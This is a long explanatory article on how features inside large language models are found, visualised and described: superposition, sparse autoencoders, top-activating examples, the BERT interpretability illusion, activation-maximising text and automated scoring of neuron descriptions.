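# How the features inside large language models are visualised, and what they respond to

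## Neurons, features and the ways of looking at them

A large language model turns text into numbers, transforms those numbers many times, and ends with a prediction about text. Anyone who runs the model can save every intermediate number, but it is harder to know what the numbers mean, because no programmer chose them. They result from training, the long automatic adjustment of the model's weights to improve its predictions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks carry out their computations, search these numbers for parts that track something recognisable in the text, such as that it is in French or that it mentions a dog. A property that the model represents in this way is called a feature.

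Researchers visualise features in several ways, including passages of text with the relevant words highlighted and maps with thousands of dots. All of these methods depend on a few ideas about how a model stores information. Most also depend on a hypothesis called superposition, which many in the field accept but which is still open to dispute.

### From token to vector

The model first cuts its input into tokens, which are common words or pieces of words. It has a learned vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, for every token in its vocabulary. The list has 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 in Mistral 7B and the first 7B Llama, and 12,288 in GPT-3 (Luisto, 2025, *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*). At this stage the vector doesn't depend on context, so the token "bank" gets the same one in a sentence about rivers as in a sentence about loans.

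Context comes in through the layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions in the text. Each position produces a query, a key and a value, all of them shorter vectors computed from the vector at that position; the better one position's query matches another's key, the more of the other's value flows in. The second part, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward layer), works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector that is already there:

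x becomes x + attention(x and the vectors at other positions)

x becomes x + MLP(x)

Each token position has a running total that every layer reads from and adds to. Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) named this total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the total by one more matrix, the unembedding, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. A model that predicts the next token converts these scores into each token's probability of coming next.

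Neurons live in the MLP. As Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, describes it, the MLP projects the residual vector up into a wider space, applies a nonlinear function there, and projects the result back down. Each coordinate of the wider space is a neuron. Its activation on a given token is a single number,

a = σ(w · x + b)

where w is the neuron's list of input weights, b is a constant, and the dot product w · x multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The dot product is large when x points the same way as w. The function σ is often ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone, or a smoother relative of it. The neuron then adds a fixed output vector of its own to the residual stream, scaled by a.

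That nonlinear function is the reason to look at single neurons. If you rotated the whole residual stream and undid the rotation in all the weights that read from it, the model would behave the same, but every coordinate would hold a different number. So there is no reason to expect coordinate 17 of the residual stream to mean anything. A rotation inside the MLP can't be undone this way, because σ acts on each coordinate separately. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) say in *Toy Models of Superposition* that such a space has a privileged basis, which makes features more likely to line up with its axes but doesn't guarantee that they will.

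### Features as directions

If features need not line up with coordinates, where are they? The usual answer is that a feature is a direction in the space of activations. The classic evidence comes from older models of word meaning, in which the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen", as though one direction stood for gender and another for royalty. More recent work has extended the idea to large models: *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) lists truthfulness, sentiment and refusal among the concepts for which researchers have found directions in the residual stream. Written out, the claim is that an activation vector is roughly a weighted sum,

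x ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

where each w is the fixed direction of one feature and each f says how strongly that feature is present on this token. To read off a feature, take the dot product of x with its direction. A neuron in the next MLP does just that, which is one of the reasons Elhage and colleagues give for expecting networks to favour this format: the next layer can pick up a feature stored as a direction in a single step.

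The definition of a feature is less settled than the formula suggests. Elhage and colleagues considered counting any function of the input as a feature, which is too broad. They also considered counting only properties that humans can understand, which is too narrow, since a model may have found something we do not yet understand. They leaned towards defining a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, but admitted that this is slightly circular. Some concepts also seem to lie on circles or curves rather than along a single direction.

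### Polysemantic neurons

Displaying the text that excites a neuron shows a single feature only if the neuron corresponds to one. This is sometimes the case in image models, where some neurons respond cleanly to curves. Elhage and colleagues report that clean neurons seem rare in language models. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things with no apparent connection. Neurons in the brain may not correspond neatly to single features either. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) recall in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* that the neuron famous for responding to pictures of Jennifer Aniston also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*.

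According to the superposition hypothesis, a model has more features to represent than it has dimensions, so it represents them as directions that are nearly at right angles. Most features therefore cannot have a neuron to themselves, and a single neuron responds a little to many of them.

Polysemantic neurons have been observed, but superposition is only one explanation for them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of polysemantic neurons without superposition. If two features each have their own neuron and both directions are rotated together by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features. The directions are still at right angles, so the features don't overlap, and reversing the rotation gives each feature its own neuron again. The survey also describes models that had more than enough neurons for their features, but in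 which random starting weights put several features on the same neuron and training left them there. A neuron that seems to respond to unrelated things may also track a single concept that the observer doesn't know. In 2026, researchers working with the Qwen and Llama models argued for reading neurons directly. Superposition is still the idea behind most of the tools, and two small calculations make it much easier to judge.

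### Three features in a plane

Ivanitskiy and colleagues use the primary colours to show how three features can be stored in a space with only two dimensions. Red, green and blue each get a direction of length one, and the three directions sit 120 degrees apart, as far from one another as three directions in a plane can be. The dot product of any two is −1/2. The stored vector is the sum of the active directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength. To read a feature back, one takes the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction and applies ReLU, which sets negative values to zero.

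| True strengths (red, green, blue) | Dot products | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only red is active, green and blue each pick up interference of −0.5, but the threshold removes it and the readout is perfect. Three features can therefore fit into two dimensions if only one is active at a time.

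When red and green are both at full strength, the readout shows only those two colours, each at half its true strength. If green is weaker, at 0.4, it disappears from the readout, and red looks slightly fainter than it is. A better decoder could still recover the mixture as long as at most two colours are active, because each point in the plane then corresponds to exactly one mixture. When all three are active, information is lost. Equal amounts of red, green and blue cancel out, so white lands on the same point as black and no decoder can tell them apart.

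How much this matters depends on how often features coincide. If each colour is active on one token in a hundred, independently of the others, then at least one is active on about 3 tokens in 100, and two or more on about 3 in 10,000. The readout therefore goes wrong on roughly one per cent of the tokens where any colour is active. Shi and colleagues calculate the error for a smaller case, in which two on-off features share a single number, one pushing it up and the other pushing it down. If each is on with probability p, sharing gives an expected squared error of 2p², while storing one feature perfectly and dropping the other gives p. Sharing is better whenever p is below one half, and at p = 0.01 its error is fifty times smaller.

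Elhage and colleagues tested whether a network would find such an arrangement by itself. They trained small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it represented four, in two opposite pairs. At 90 per cent, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. This is good evidence that superposition can happen, but the researchers write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

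### Room in 4,096 dimensions

Intuitions from the plane mislead badly in high dimensions. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) shows that almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its equator, whichever point one picks as the north pole. This means that any given direction is almost at right angles to nearly every other.

Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles, and we can calculate how close they typically come. The cosine of the angle between two vectors of length one is their dot product, which is zero at a right angle. If we rotate the n-dimensional space so that the first vector lies along an axis, the cosine is one coordinate of the second. That coordinate is equally likely to be positive or negative, so it averages zero. The squares of the n coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/n, and the cosine has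 a standard deviation of 1/√n. In two dimensions that is about 0.71. In 4,096 dimensions, the width of Mistral 7B, it is 1/64, or about 0.016, which puts the typical pair within a degree or so of a right angle.

A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for at least about 28,000 directions, nearly seven per dimension, if every pair must have a cosine between −0.1 and 0.1, meaning an angle between 84 and 96 degrees. Gorban, Tyukin and colleagues (2015), in *Approximation with Random Bases*, count such directions by drawing them at random. In n dimensions, the chance that a given pair's cosine falls outside the range −ε to ε is at most about e^(−nε²/2). For n = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, this is e^(−20.48), a little over one in a billion. N directions form about N²/2 pairs, and by the union bound, the chance that at least one pair fails is no greater than the sum of the chances for all of them. If N is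 e^(nε²/4) = e^(10.24), about 28,000, that sum is one half. A random draw of 28,000 directions therefore works at least half the time, so such sets certainly exist.

The formula is exponential in n, which is why people often say that the number of possible features grows exponentially with width. The same lower bound gives about 22 trillion directions at GPT-3's width of 12,288, but only seven at the smallest GPT-2's width of 768, where it is useless because 768 exactly perpendicular directions are already available. Constructing the directions carefully yields more of them than choosing at random, and Luisto estimates that between a thousand and a hundred thousand are achievable in 768 dimensions. Nobody knows the true maximum, and finding it is closely related to the unsolved problem of packing spheres in high dimensions.

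Features that fit in the same space can still be hard to read, because each active feature can add error to the readings of the others. Suppose ten others are active at full strength, each with a cosine of 0.1 to the one we want. In the worst case the errors all have the same sign and add up to 1, as much as the feature itself. If the directions are random, the errors mostly cancel and leave about √10/64, or 0.05. Which case is closer to the truth depends on the model, and trained models do not arrange their vectors at random. Luisto measured the cosines between GPT-2's input vectors for different tokens and found an average of 0.27, where random directions would average zero. For one version of BERT the average was 0.44. Each of these vectors is presumably a mixture of many features, so the features themselves could still be nearly perpendicular, but the averages show how far real activations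 are from the random case.

### Recovering the directions

In the colour example we knew the three directions in advance. In a real model nobody does. The standard tool for estimating them is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE: a second, much simpler network that learns to rebuild the model's activations out of a few pieces at a time. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, use the following version. Let x be an activation vector, taken for instance from the residual stream in the middle of the model. The encoder computes an activation for each feature i:

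fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + aᵢ)

The decoder adds up the features' directions, each times its activation:

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over a great many tokens:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The encoder is a more flexible version of the readout from the colour example. The vector eᵢ is the direction feature i responds to, and the constant aᵢ shifts the threshold; a negative value filters out small positive interference that a plain ReLU would let through. In the decoder, dᵢ is the direction people usually mean by "the feature", and c is a constant starting point shared by all tokens. There are more features than dimensions, often many times more, and the full set is the SAE's dictionary.

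The first term of the loss is the squared distance between the original vector and its reconstruction. On its own it would be of little use, because a network with so many units could copy its input through. The second term prevents this by penalising each feature in proportion to its activation, so that minimising the loss leaves nearly all features at zero on any one token. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each fᵢ is multiplied by ‖dᵢ‖, the length of its direction, because otherwise the SAE could make every fᵢ tiny and every dᵢ huge, and get the same reconstruction with almost no penalty.

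The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate how strong features are. Suppose a vector contains a single feature with true strength s, along a decoder direction of length one. If the SAE gives the feature an activation of f, the loss is (s − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = s − λ/2. The activation is therefore too low by λ/2, and a feature weaker than λ/2 gets an activation of zero.

The loss rewards rebuilding x from few parts, regardless of what those parts mean or what the model does with its activations. Different dictionaries may do this about equally well. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 result in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests. An SAE feature is therefore only a candidate for a meaningful feature, and someone still has to look at what it responds to.

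### Four displays

The most common display is highlighted text. Researchers run a large corpus through the model, collect the passages on which a neuron or feature fires most strongly (its top-activating examples), and shade each token by its activation. Templeton and colleagues use a scale from white to orange. Often a language model then reads the examples and proposes a label. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) walks through this step.

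A feature can also be described by the output tokens it promotes. Multiplying the feature's direction by the unembedding matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones the feature pushes the model towards, ignoring whatever the later layers do with it.

A projection draws each feature as a dot on a flat map, with similar features close together. Hussein and colleagues map 16,384 features of Google's Gemma this way. The features are thousands of nearly perpendicular directions, and a flat map cannot preserve the angles between them, so every such map is distorted.

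In steering, researchers set a feature's activation by hand, put the altered vector back into the model, and watch how the output changes. Unlike the other displays, steering can show that a direction affects what the model writes. But Grindrod points out that a noticeable effect usually requires an activation far above any the feature would reach by itself, and that setting it so high often breaks the model.

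## BERT: neurons whose apparent meaning changes with the text searched

Researchers were interpreting neurons by the text that activates them before transformers existed. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015) trained recurrent networks, which read one character at a time and carry a memory forward, on *War and Peace* and on the source code of the Linux kernel. They coloured each character by the value of a single memory cell, from red for −1 to blue for +1, and some cells were easy to interpret. One switched on inside quotation marks and tracked a quotation for about 230 characters, although training could directly pick up links only between characters up to 100 apart. Another grew stronger as the indentation of the code deepened.

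In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) found a unit that tracked sentiment. Their network, built at OpenAI, had 4,096 units and learned to predict the next byte of 82 million Amazon reviews. Using that unit alone, they classified film reviews as positive or negative with 92.3 per cent accuracy, against 92.9 per cent using all 4,096. When they fixed the unit at +1, the network wrote positive reviews, and at −1 it wrote negative ones, though some of the negative reviews contained a kind sentence. They concluded that the unit held almost everything the network retained about sentiment.

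That conclusion was too strong. Donnelly and Roegiest, in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, removed the unit and retrained the classifier without it. Accuracy on the film reviews fell by only half a percentage point. On a second set of reviews, accuracy rose slightly, and a hundred units picked at random usually did better than the sentiment unit alone. The unit does track sentiment, but plenty of information about sentiment is spread across the other units.

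### One neuron, four corpora

Both of these early networks had learned from a narrow range of text, and the researchers examined them on similar text. BERT, published by Google in 2018, is a more general transformer model that learns to fill in missing words from the text on both sides. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) asked whether a BERT neuron that seems to mean one thing in one corpus still means it in another.

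BERT puts a special marker in front of every input, and people often use the last layer's vector at that marker as a summary of the whole sentence. In the study, each of the vector's 768 coordinates counts as a "neuron". These differ from the MLP neurons of the previous section, and there is less reason to expect them to mean anything.

The researchers studied single coordinates and directions that combine many of them. They searched four corpora: questions from the website Quora, a test set of questions paired with sentences from Wikipedia, Wikipedia itself, and a large collection of books. Annotators read the top-activating sentences from each corpus and looked for shared patterns.

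A neuron could seem to encode a single, simple concept in one corpus and a different one in the next, when it actually encoded something far more complex than either.

The illusion also appeared with the combined directions. An arbitrary combination has no special role in BERT, yet its top-activating sentences can still share a theme. A shared theme is therefore weak evidence that training made a neuron detect that theme.

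An arbitrary direction in BERT's space can produce a theme partly because sentences with similar content lie close together. The space is like a map on which each house is a sentence and each town is a topic. The ten houses farthest in any direction, say north, will probably all be in the same town, because houses are clustered in towns. This does not mean that "north" represents that town, or that a house halfway up the map is halfway to being in it.

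A neuron's apparent meaning also changes because each corpus covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences. Quora has many questions but hardly any narrative, while novels have plenty of narrative but few encyclopaedia entries. The ten sentences that activate a neuron most strongly can therefore share one theme in one corpus and a different theme in another.

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of concept that a direction can stand for, and the map helps here too:

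- A global concept varies with the direction everywhere. In June the days get longer as one travels north, in any country on Earth.
- A dataset-level concept does so only within one corpus. Going north means colder weather in Europe, but warmer weather in Australia.
- A local concept holds only in a small region of the space. In one particular town the northern streets may have the larger gardens, which says nothing about the next town.

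A list of top-activating sentences from one corpus looks the same in all three cases. Searching a second corpus can show that a concept was specific to the first, so the study's main practical advice is to test every interpretation on several datasets. An interpretation that holds across corpora could still be wrong, because the corpora may share the same gaps.

The result may be weaker for MLP neurons and sparse autoencoder features, which are more likely to have meanings of their own. But researchers interpret those with the same kind of list, and such lists have another weakness even when the corpus is broad.

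### What the top ten leave out

Suppose a neuron fires on 10,000 sentences in a corpus. Of these, 500 cite a law, and the other 9,500 contain a date and have nothing to do with the law. The numbers are invented:

| Activation | Sentences citing a law | Sentences with a date |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 250 | 0 |
| 6 to 8 | 200 | 200 |
| 4 to 6 | 50 | 4,500 |
| 2 to 4 | 0 | 4,500 |
| 0 to 2 | 0 | 300 |

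The 250 sentences that activate the neuron most strongly all cite a law, but 95 per cent of all the sentences that activate it do not. Anyone who reads only the top ten will call it a law neuron, and would reach the same conclusion after reading all 250.

Taking two sentences from each row of the table works much better. On average, about three of those ten sentences will cite a law and seven will contain a date, and the sample will also show that the law sentences are at the top.

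The choice of bands matters. A common alternative is to rank the sentences and cut the ranking into equal parts, called quantiles. The top fifth then holds 2,000 sentences, of which at most 500 cite a law. Two random picks from each fifth would miss the law sentences more than half the time, which is the opposite mistake. With eight picks from each fifth, forty in all, the risk drops to about one in ten. Showing both the very top sentences and a sample from lower down is safest.

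Real networks behave like this. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) describes an image model that had learned a known bias, which was visible in the images with mid-range activations but not in those with the highest. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), a thesis on image classifiers, reports that an algorithm gave 100 random units a different mix of labels depending on the level of activation it examined.

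In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared examples that activated the same language model features strongly and weakly. The features that scored best on their interpretability test did well across the whole range of activations. For the others, accuracy dropped more sharply from the strongest examples to the weakest. For many features, though not all, a clear theme in the strongest examples is therefore a poor guide to the weaker ones.

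Some researchers have responded by using examples from a range of activation levels. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), Paulo, Mallen and colleagues give a language model 40 examples from different quantiles before it writes a description. The dashboards in *Sparse Transformer* (2026) show passages at several levels of activation. However, the pipeline in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) still derives each description from the ten highest-activating sentences.

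The same bias can enter when people check a description. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) points out that raters who see only the strongest examples learn nothing about the weaker ones. They also never see text that fits the description but doesn't activate the neuron, so a neuron described as responding to laws could pass the check even if it doesn't respond to most of them.

### Writing the text instead of searching for it

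Researchers can avoid searching a corpus by constructing an input that activates a neuron as strongly as possible. This is an established technique for image models. Researchers start from noise, compute how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the neuron's activation, adjust every pixel slightly in the direction that increases it, and repeat.

Text can't be changed in such small steps. Bäuerle and Wexler (2020), in *What does BERT dream of?*, point out that a pixel can fade gradually from green to red, but there is nothing between the words "green" and "red". One could adjust the tokens' vectors instead, but the resulting vectors may be far from those of any real token.

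One procedure tried on BERT gave the model a weighted blend of many tokens at each position, then gradually forced each blend towards a single token. It started from sentences that already activated the target neuron strongly, yet often failed even to match that starting activation.

In one run, "hands" was the best word for the position under study, but its weight in the blend was so small that it dropped out early, leaving three word fragments that barely activated the neuron. Another neuron fired strongly on "for" but not on the words with the closest vectors. A search that climbs gradually towards higher activations has nothing to guide it to such a word. Bäuerle and Wexler suspected that many of BERT's neurons are this specialised.

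Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, had more success by swapping whole tokens. Their method comes from research on attacks that make chatbots break their rules. It starts with eight random strings of 12 tokens. The gradient roughly estimates how much each token in the vocabulary would help at each position. The method then makes 32 new versions of each string, each with one token replaced by one of the 512 most promising for that position. It runs the model on all 256 versions to test how well they actually work, keeps the best, and repeats this 300 times.

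Left to itself, this search produces gibberish. Thompson and colleagues therefore score each string by

activation − λ × average surprise per token

where surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gives to the token. A small λ favours activation and a large one favours natural text. Nobody knows the best value in advance, so the method keeps one string for each of eight values, from 0.1 to 10, and the researcher chooses among them afterwards.

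The researchers ran the search 60 times on one MLP neuron in the tenth layer of Pythia-12B, an open model. The strings that activated it most contained phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.". It also fired on the Spanish "ejemplo" and the misspelling "exmaple", and combining several such phrases raised its activation further. The search produced strings with activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than those of any about equally natural text the researchers found in 500 million tokens of the training corpus. However, the search was unreliable, with the best activation in a run ranging from 2.4 to 10.2 depending on the random start.

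Above an activation of 5, almost everything that excites this neuron has to do with examples, but below 5 many unrelated strings excite it too. Optimisation cannot fix this. Because it searches for the maximum, it removes the dependence on a corpus but worsens the bias towards the strongest activations. Thompson and colleagues give this warning, citing the BERT study. For a neuron in the third layer, even the strings with the strongest activations formed no clear pattern. The neuron seemed to respond to words like "modules", to numbered list items and to the word "depending".

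*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method and two refinements of it to 205 sparse autoencoder features from Gemma and Llama models. For about 95 per cent of the features, the optimised text produced a higher activation than the strongest example from a corpus. One feature appeared from its top-activating examples to be about recent celebrities, but famous people of the past activated it even more strongly. Another had a misleading published description and fired mostly on the number "1". In these cases optimisation corrected an impression created by the corpus, which is the use the BERT study would suggest for it.

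*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) presents the most recent method, which deals with the unreliable starts. It builds many short strings from tokens to which the model assigns high probability, and keeps them in separate groups so that they don't all converge on the same phrase, before it starts swapping tokens. On 486 features of Gemma 2 2B, it beat Thompson and colleagues' method 79 per cent of the time.

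Cardoso and colleagues also question whether the text needs to be natural. Three raters, one of them an author, scored how clearly the optimised strings showed the pattern behind each of 60 features. Adding a penalty for unnatural text to a plain token-swapping search made no significant difference to the scores. Strings with higher activation tended to be clearer, and those that activated a feature more strongly than the best corpus example were nearly always understandable. ADAPT produced a string containing "Stark magnet", after the Marvel hero Tony Stark, to activate one feature for Marvel films and another for magnets at the same time. The string is hardly English, but a reader who knows the films can see what both features respond to.

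## GPT-2: machine-written descriptions of neurons and how they are scored

The annotators in the BERT study read lists of sentences themselves, which is impractical for a whole model. GPT-2 XL, the largest version of a model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 307,200 MLP neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4, a much stronger model, to write a short description of each neuron and to score it.

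GPT-4 first receives passages that activate the neuron, with each token's activation written next to it, and writes a description such as "days of the week". In a separate call, it receives only the description and some text, and predicts how strongly the neuron fires on each token, on a scale from 0 to 10. This step is called simulation. The score is the correlation between the simulated and real activations, because a good description should let someone who has never seen the neuron predict its behaviour.

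### Scoring one sentence

Write aᵢ for the real activation on token i, sᵢ for the simulated one, and ā and s̄ for their averages. The score is

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²)

It is 1 when the two sets of numbers rise and fall in exact proportion, and about 0 when they are unrelated. Here is an invented neuron that fires on days and, more weakly, on months, with simulations from three possible descriptions:

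| | The | meeting | moved | from | Tuesday | to | early | March | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 4 | |
| "days of the week" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.88 |
| "days and months" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.93 |
| "verbs" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.20 |

For "days of the week", the top of the fraction is 65 and the bottom is √(62 × 87.5), or about 73.7. The description omits months but still scores 0.88, because the strongest activation dominates the sum. Halving every simulated number would leave the score unchanged, because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

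Each neuron's published score is calculated from the pooled tokens of ten passages, five containing the neuron's top activations and five chosen at random from the corpus.

### The best 0.6 per cent

OpenAI counted "over 1,000" neurons whose descriptions scored at least 0.8, or more than 0.3 per cent of the total. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) puts the number at about 1,700, or 0.6 per cent, using the same threshold. The vast majority of descriptions scored poorly, partly because GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did. Scores rose when GPT-4 had to think of counterexamples and revise its first attempt. But a polysemantic neuron may have no accurate short description.

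Huang and colleagues checked whether the best descriptions were as good as their scores suggested. They drew 300 neurons at random from the 1,700. For each one, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and put them into sentences, and the researchers checked whether the neuron fired on them. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether that text fitted the description.

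The neurons fired on 64 per cent of the texts that fitted their descriptions, a measure of sensitivity. Only 50 per cent of the texts on which they fired fitted the description, a measure of specificity. The paper calls these figures precision and recall respectively, because it treats the description as a prediction. One neuron described as responding to days of the week fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

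A description can score almost perfectly and still fail this check. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but whose description is "year 2000 and 2001". If both years are tested equally often, the description is wrong half the time. But the five top passages all contain "2000", so scoring catches the mistake only if at least one of the five random passages contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of catching it is about 0.5 per cent.

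They also tested whether the neurons affected the model's output. For example, GPT-2 correctly completes the prompt "The year after 2023 is". If a neuron represents the year, replacing its value with the one it has when the model reads a prompt about another year should change the answer. The researchers found no evidence that the neurons affected the output in the way their descriptions implied.

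Their results also suggest that the information is spread over many neurons, as it was with sentiment in the early OpenAI network. They trained a simple classifier on the 16 neurons with the most similar descriptions, and its F1 score was 0.73, compared with 0.69 for 16 random neurons. F1 is an average of precision and recall, weighted towards the lower of the two.

### Detection and fuzzing

Researchers soon applied the same procedure to sparse autoencoder features, but these far outnumber neurons, which makes simulation expensive. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated in 2024 that describing and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $200,000 with earlier methods and $1,300 with its own.

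Most of the saving comes from asking whether a feature fires, which is an easier question than how strongly. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues argue that a description should mainly predict whether the feature fires, because an SAE feature is at zero on nearly all text.

In their detection test, a language model reads the description and a set of passages, and decides whether each passage activates the feature. In the fuzzing test, each passage has some tokens marked, and the model decides whether the marks are in the right place. For a feature that fires on weekdays, a mark in "She left on Tuesday" would be correct on "Tuesday" and incorrect on "left". A description that names the right word but ignores its context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so the researchers recommend using both.

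People rated how well 81 descriptions fitted 700 passages, and their ratings were used to see which test agreed best with human judgement. The costs below assume that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model does the scoring, except in the embedding test, where a small model turns the description and each passage into vectors and compares them.

| Test | Cost per 100,000 features | Rank correlation with human ratings |
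|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
| Simulation | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Embedding | $50 | 0.32 |

Fuzzing therefore takes less compute than simulation and, at least on this small sample, agrees more closely with human judgment. SAE features scored much higher than neurons on these tests, even when the researchers counted only the most active neurons on each token. Goodfire, an interpretability company, later used similar tests to argue for reading neurons directly.

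*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports median accuracies of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing. Guessing on a balanced test would give 0.5.

### What a high score can hide

A test is easy if the passages that don't activate the feature have nothing to do with its description. Suppose a feature fires only on "Tuesday", but its description is "days of the week". The test has 100 passages that activate the feature and 100 random ones that don't. If four of the random passages mention another weekday, the scorer gets only those four wrong, for an accuracy of 98 per cent. If all 100 passages that don't activate the feature mention another weekday, accuracy falls to 50 per cent for the same description.

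In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (2025), Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi therefore look for sentences that do not activate the feature but closely resemble ones that do. These are much more likely to expose a description that is too broad.

Testing only on strong activations hides a different mistake, which is a description that is too narrow. For the invented neuron of the previous section, the description "citations of law" would score perfectly on the 250 sentences that activate the neuron most strongly, but it would match only one in twenty of a random sample of all the sentences that activate it.

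Paulo and colleagues measured this effect using activating passages from every tenth of the activation range. Descriptions based only on the top examples were better at ruling out passages that don't activate the feature, but they missed more weak activations. Sampling from the whole range, though, can produce descriptions so broad that they fit almost anything.

Balanced tests also make descriptions look more useful for searching a corpus than they are. Paulo and colleagues estimate that fewer than one passage in 10,000 activates a given SAE feature. Suppose the rate is one in 10,000, and the scorer is right 75 per cent of the time whether or not a passage activates the feature. In a million passages, it will pick out 75 of the 100 that activate the feature, along with about 250,000 that don't, so only about one in 3,300 of its picks will be right. The scorer may make fewer errors on random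 text, but they would have to be very rare for most of its picks to be right.

Feldhus and Kopf (2025) point out in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* that a high simulation score may reflect the simulator's skill at spotting patterns as much as the quality of the description.

Even an accurate description does not show that the SAE has found something the model learned. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. A language model can describe a theme well even if the theme comes from an arbitrary direction, as in the BERT study.

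A feature may also respond to something that accompanies the concept in its description. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) study features that are more active on reasoning than on other text. Such a feature might respond to reasoning, or just to words like "therefore". They insert tokens into text to test whether these alone activate the feature, and have a language model look for counterexamples. Their analysis of a simplified case suggests that SAEs might favour such cues because the sparsity penalty can keep a simple signal that is always present and suppress the more varied activity that comes with it.

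### Describing what a feature does to the output

All of these tests concern the text that activates a feature, so they provide little evidence of how the model uses it. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that fires on full stops, which the model might use to start the next word with a capital letter or to count sentences.

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) generated descriptions from a feature's effect on the model's output. One method uses the unembedding matrix to find the tokens that the feature promotes and suppresses most. The other sets the feature to a high value while the model reads 32 random snippets of text, and finds the tokens whose scores change the most. In both methods, a language model then describes the tokens.

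The researchers compared these descriptions with ordinary ones, written from top-activating examples, on two tests. In the input test, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the first five had a higher average activation. In the output test, the researchers steered the model with the feature and then with each of two random features. A language model then had to pick which of the three sets of text matched the description. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

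Descriptions from top-activating examples did better than those from the unembedding method on the input test, but worse on the output test. For features from Gemma 2's residual stream, they led to the right choice of steered text 49 per cent of the time, against 56 per cent for the unembedding method. The gap is modest and the output test is noisy, but the pattern held across the models. Combining both kinds of evidence usually worked best on both tests.

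One feature fires on text about business competition and promotes words to do with war. Together, its input and output descriptions suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would convey by itself. Among 100 Gemma features whose descriptions had passed both tests, the researchers judged the input and output descriptions similar in 41 cases. In 23 they complemented each other, as in the example above, in another 23 the output description was a more general version of the input one, and in 13 there was no clear relation.

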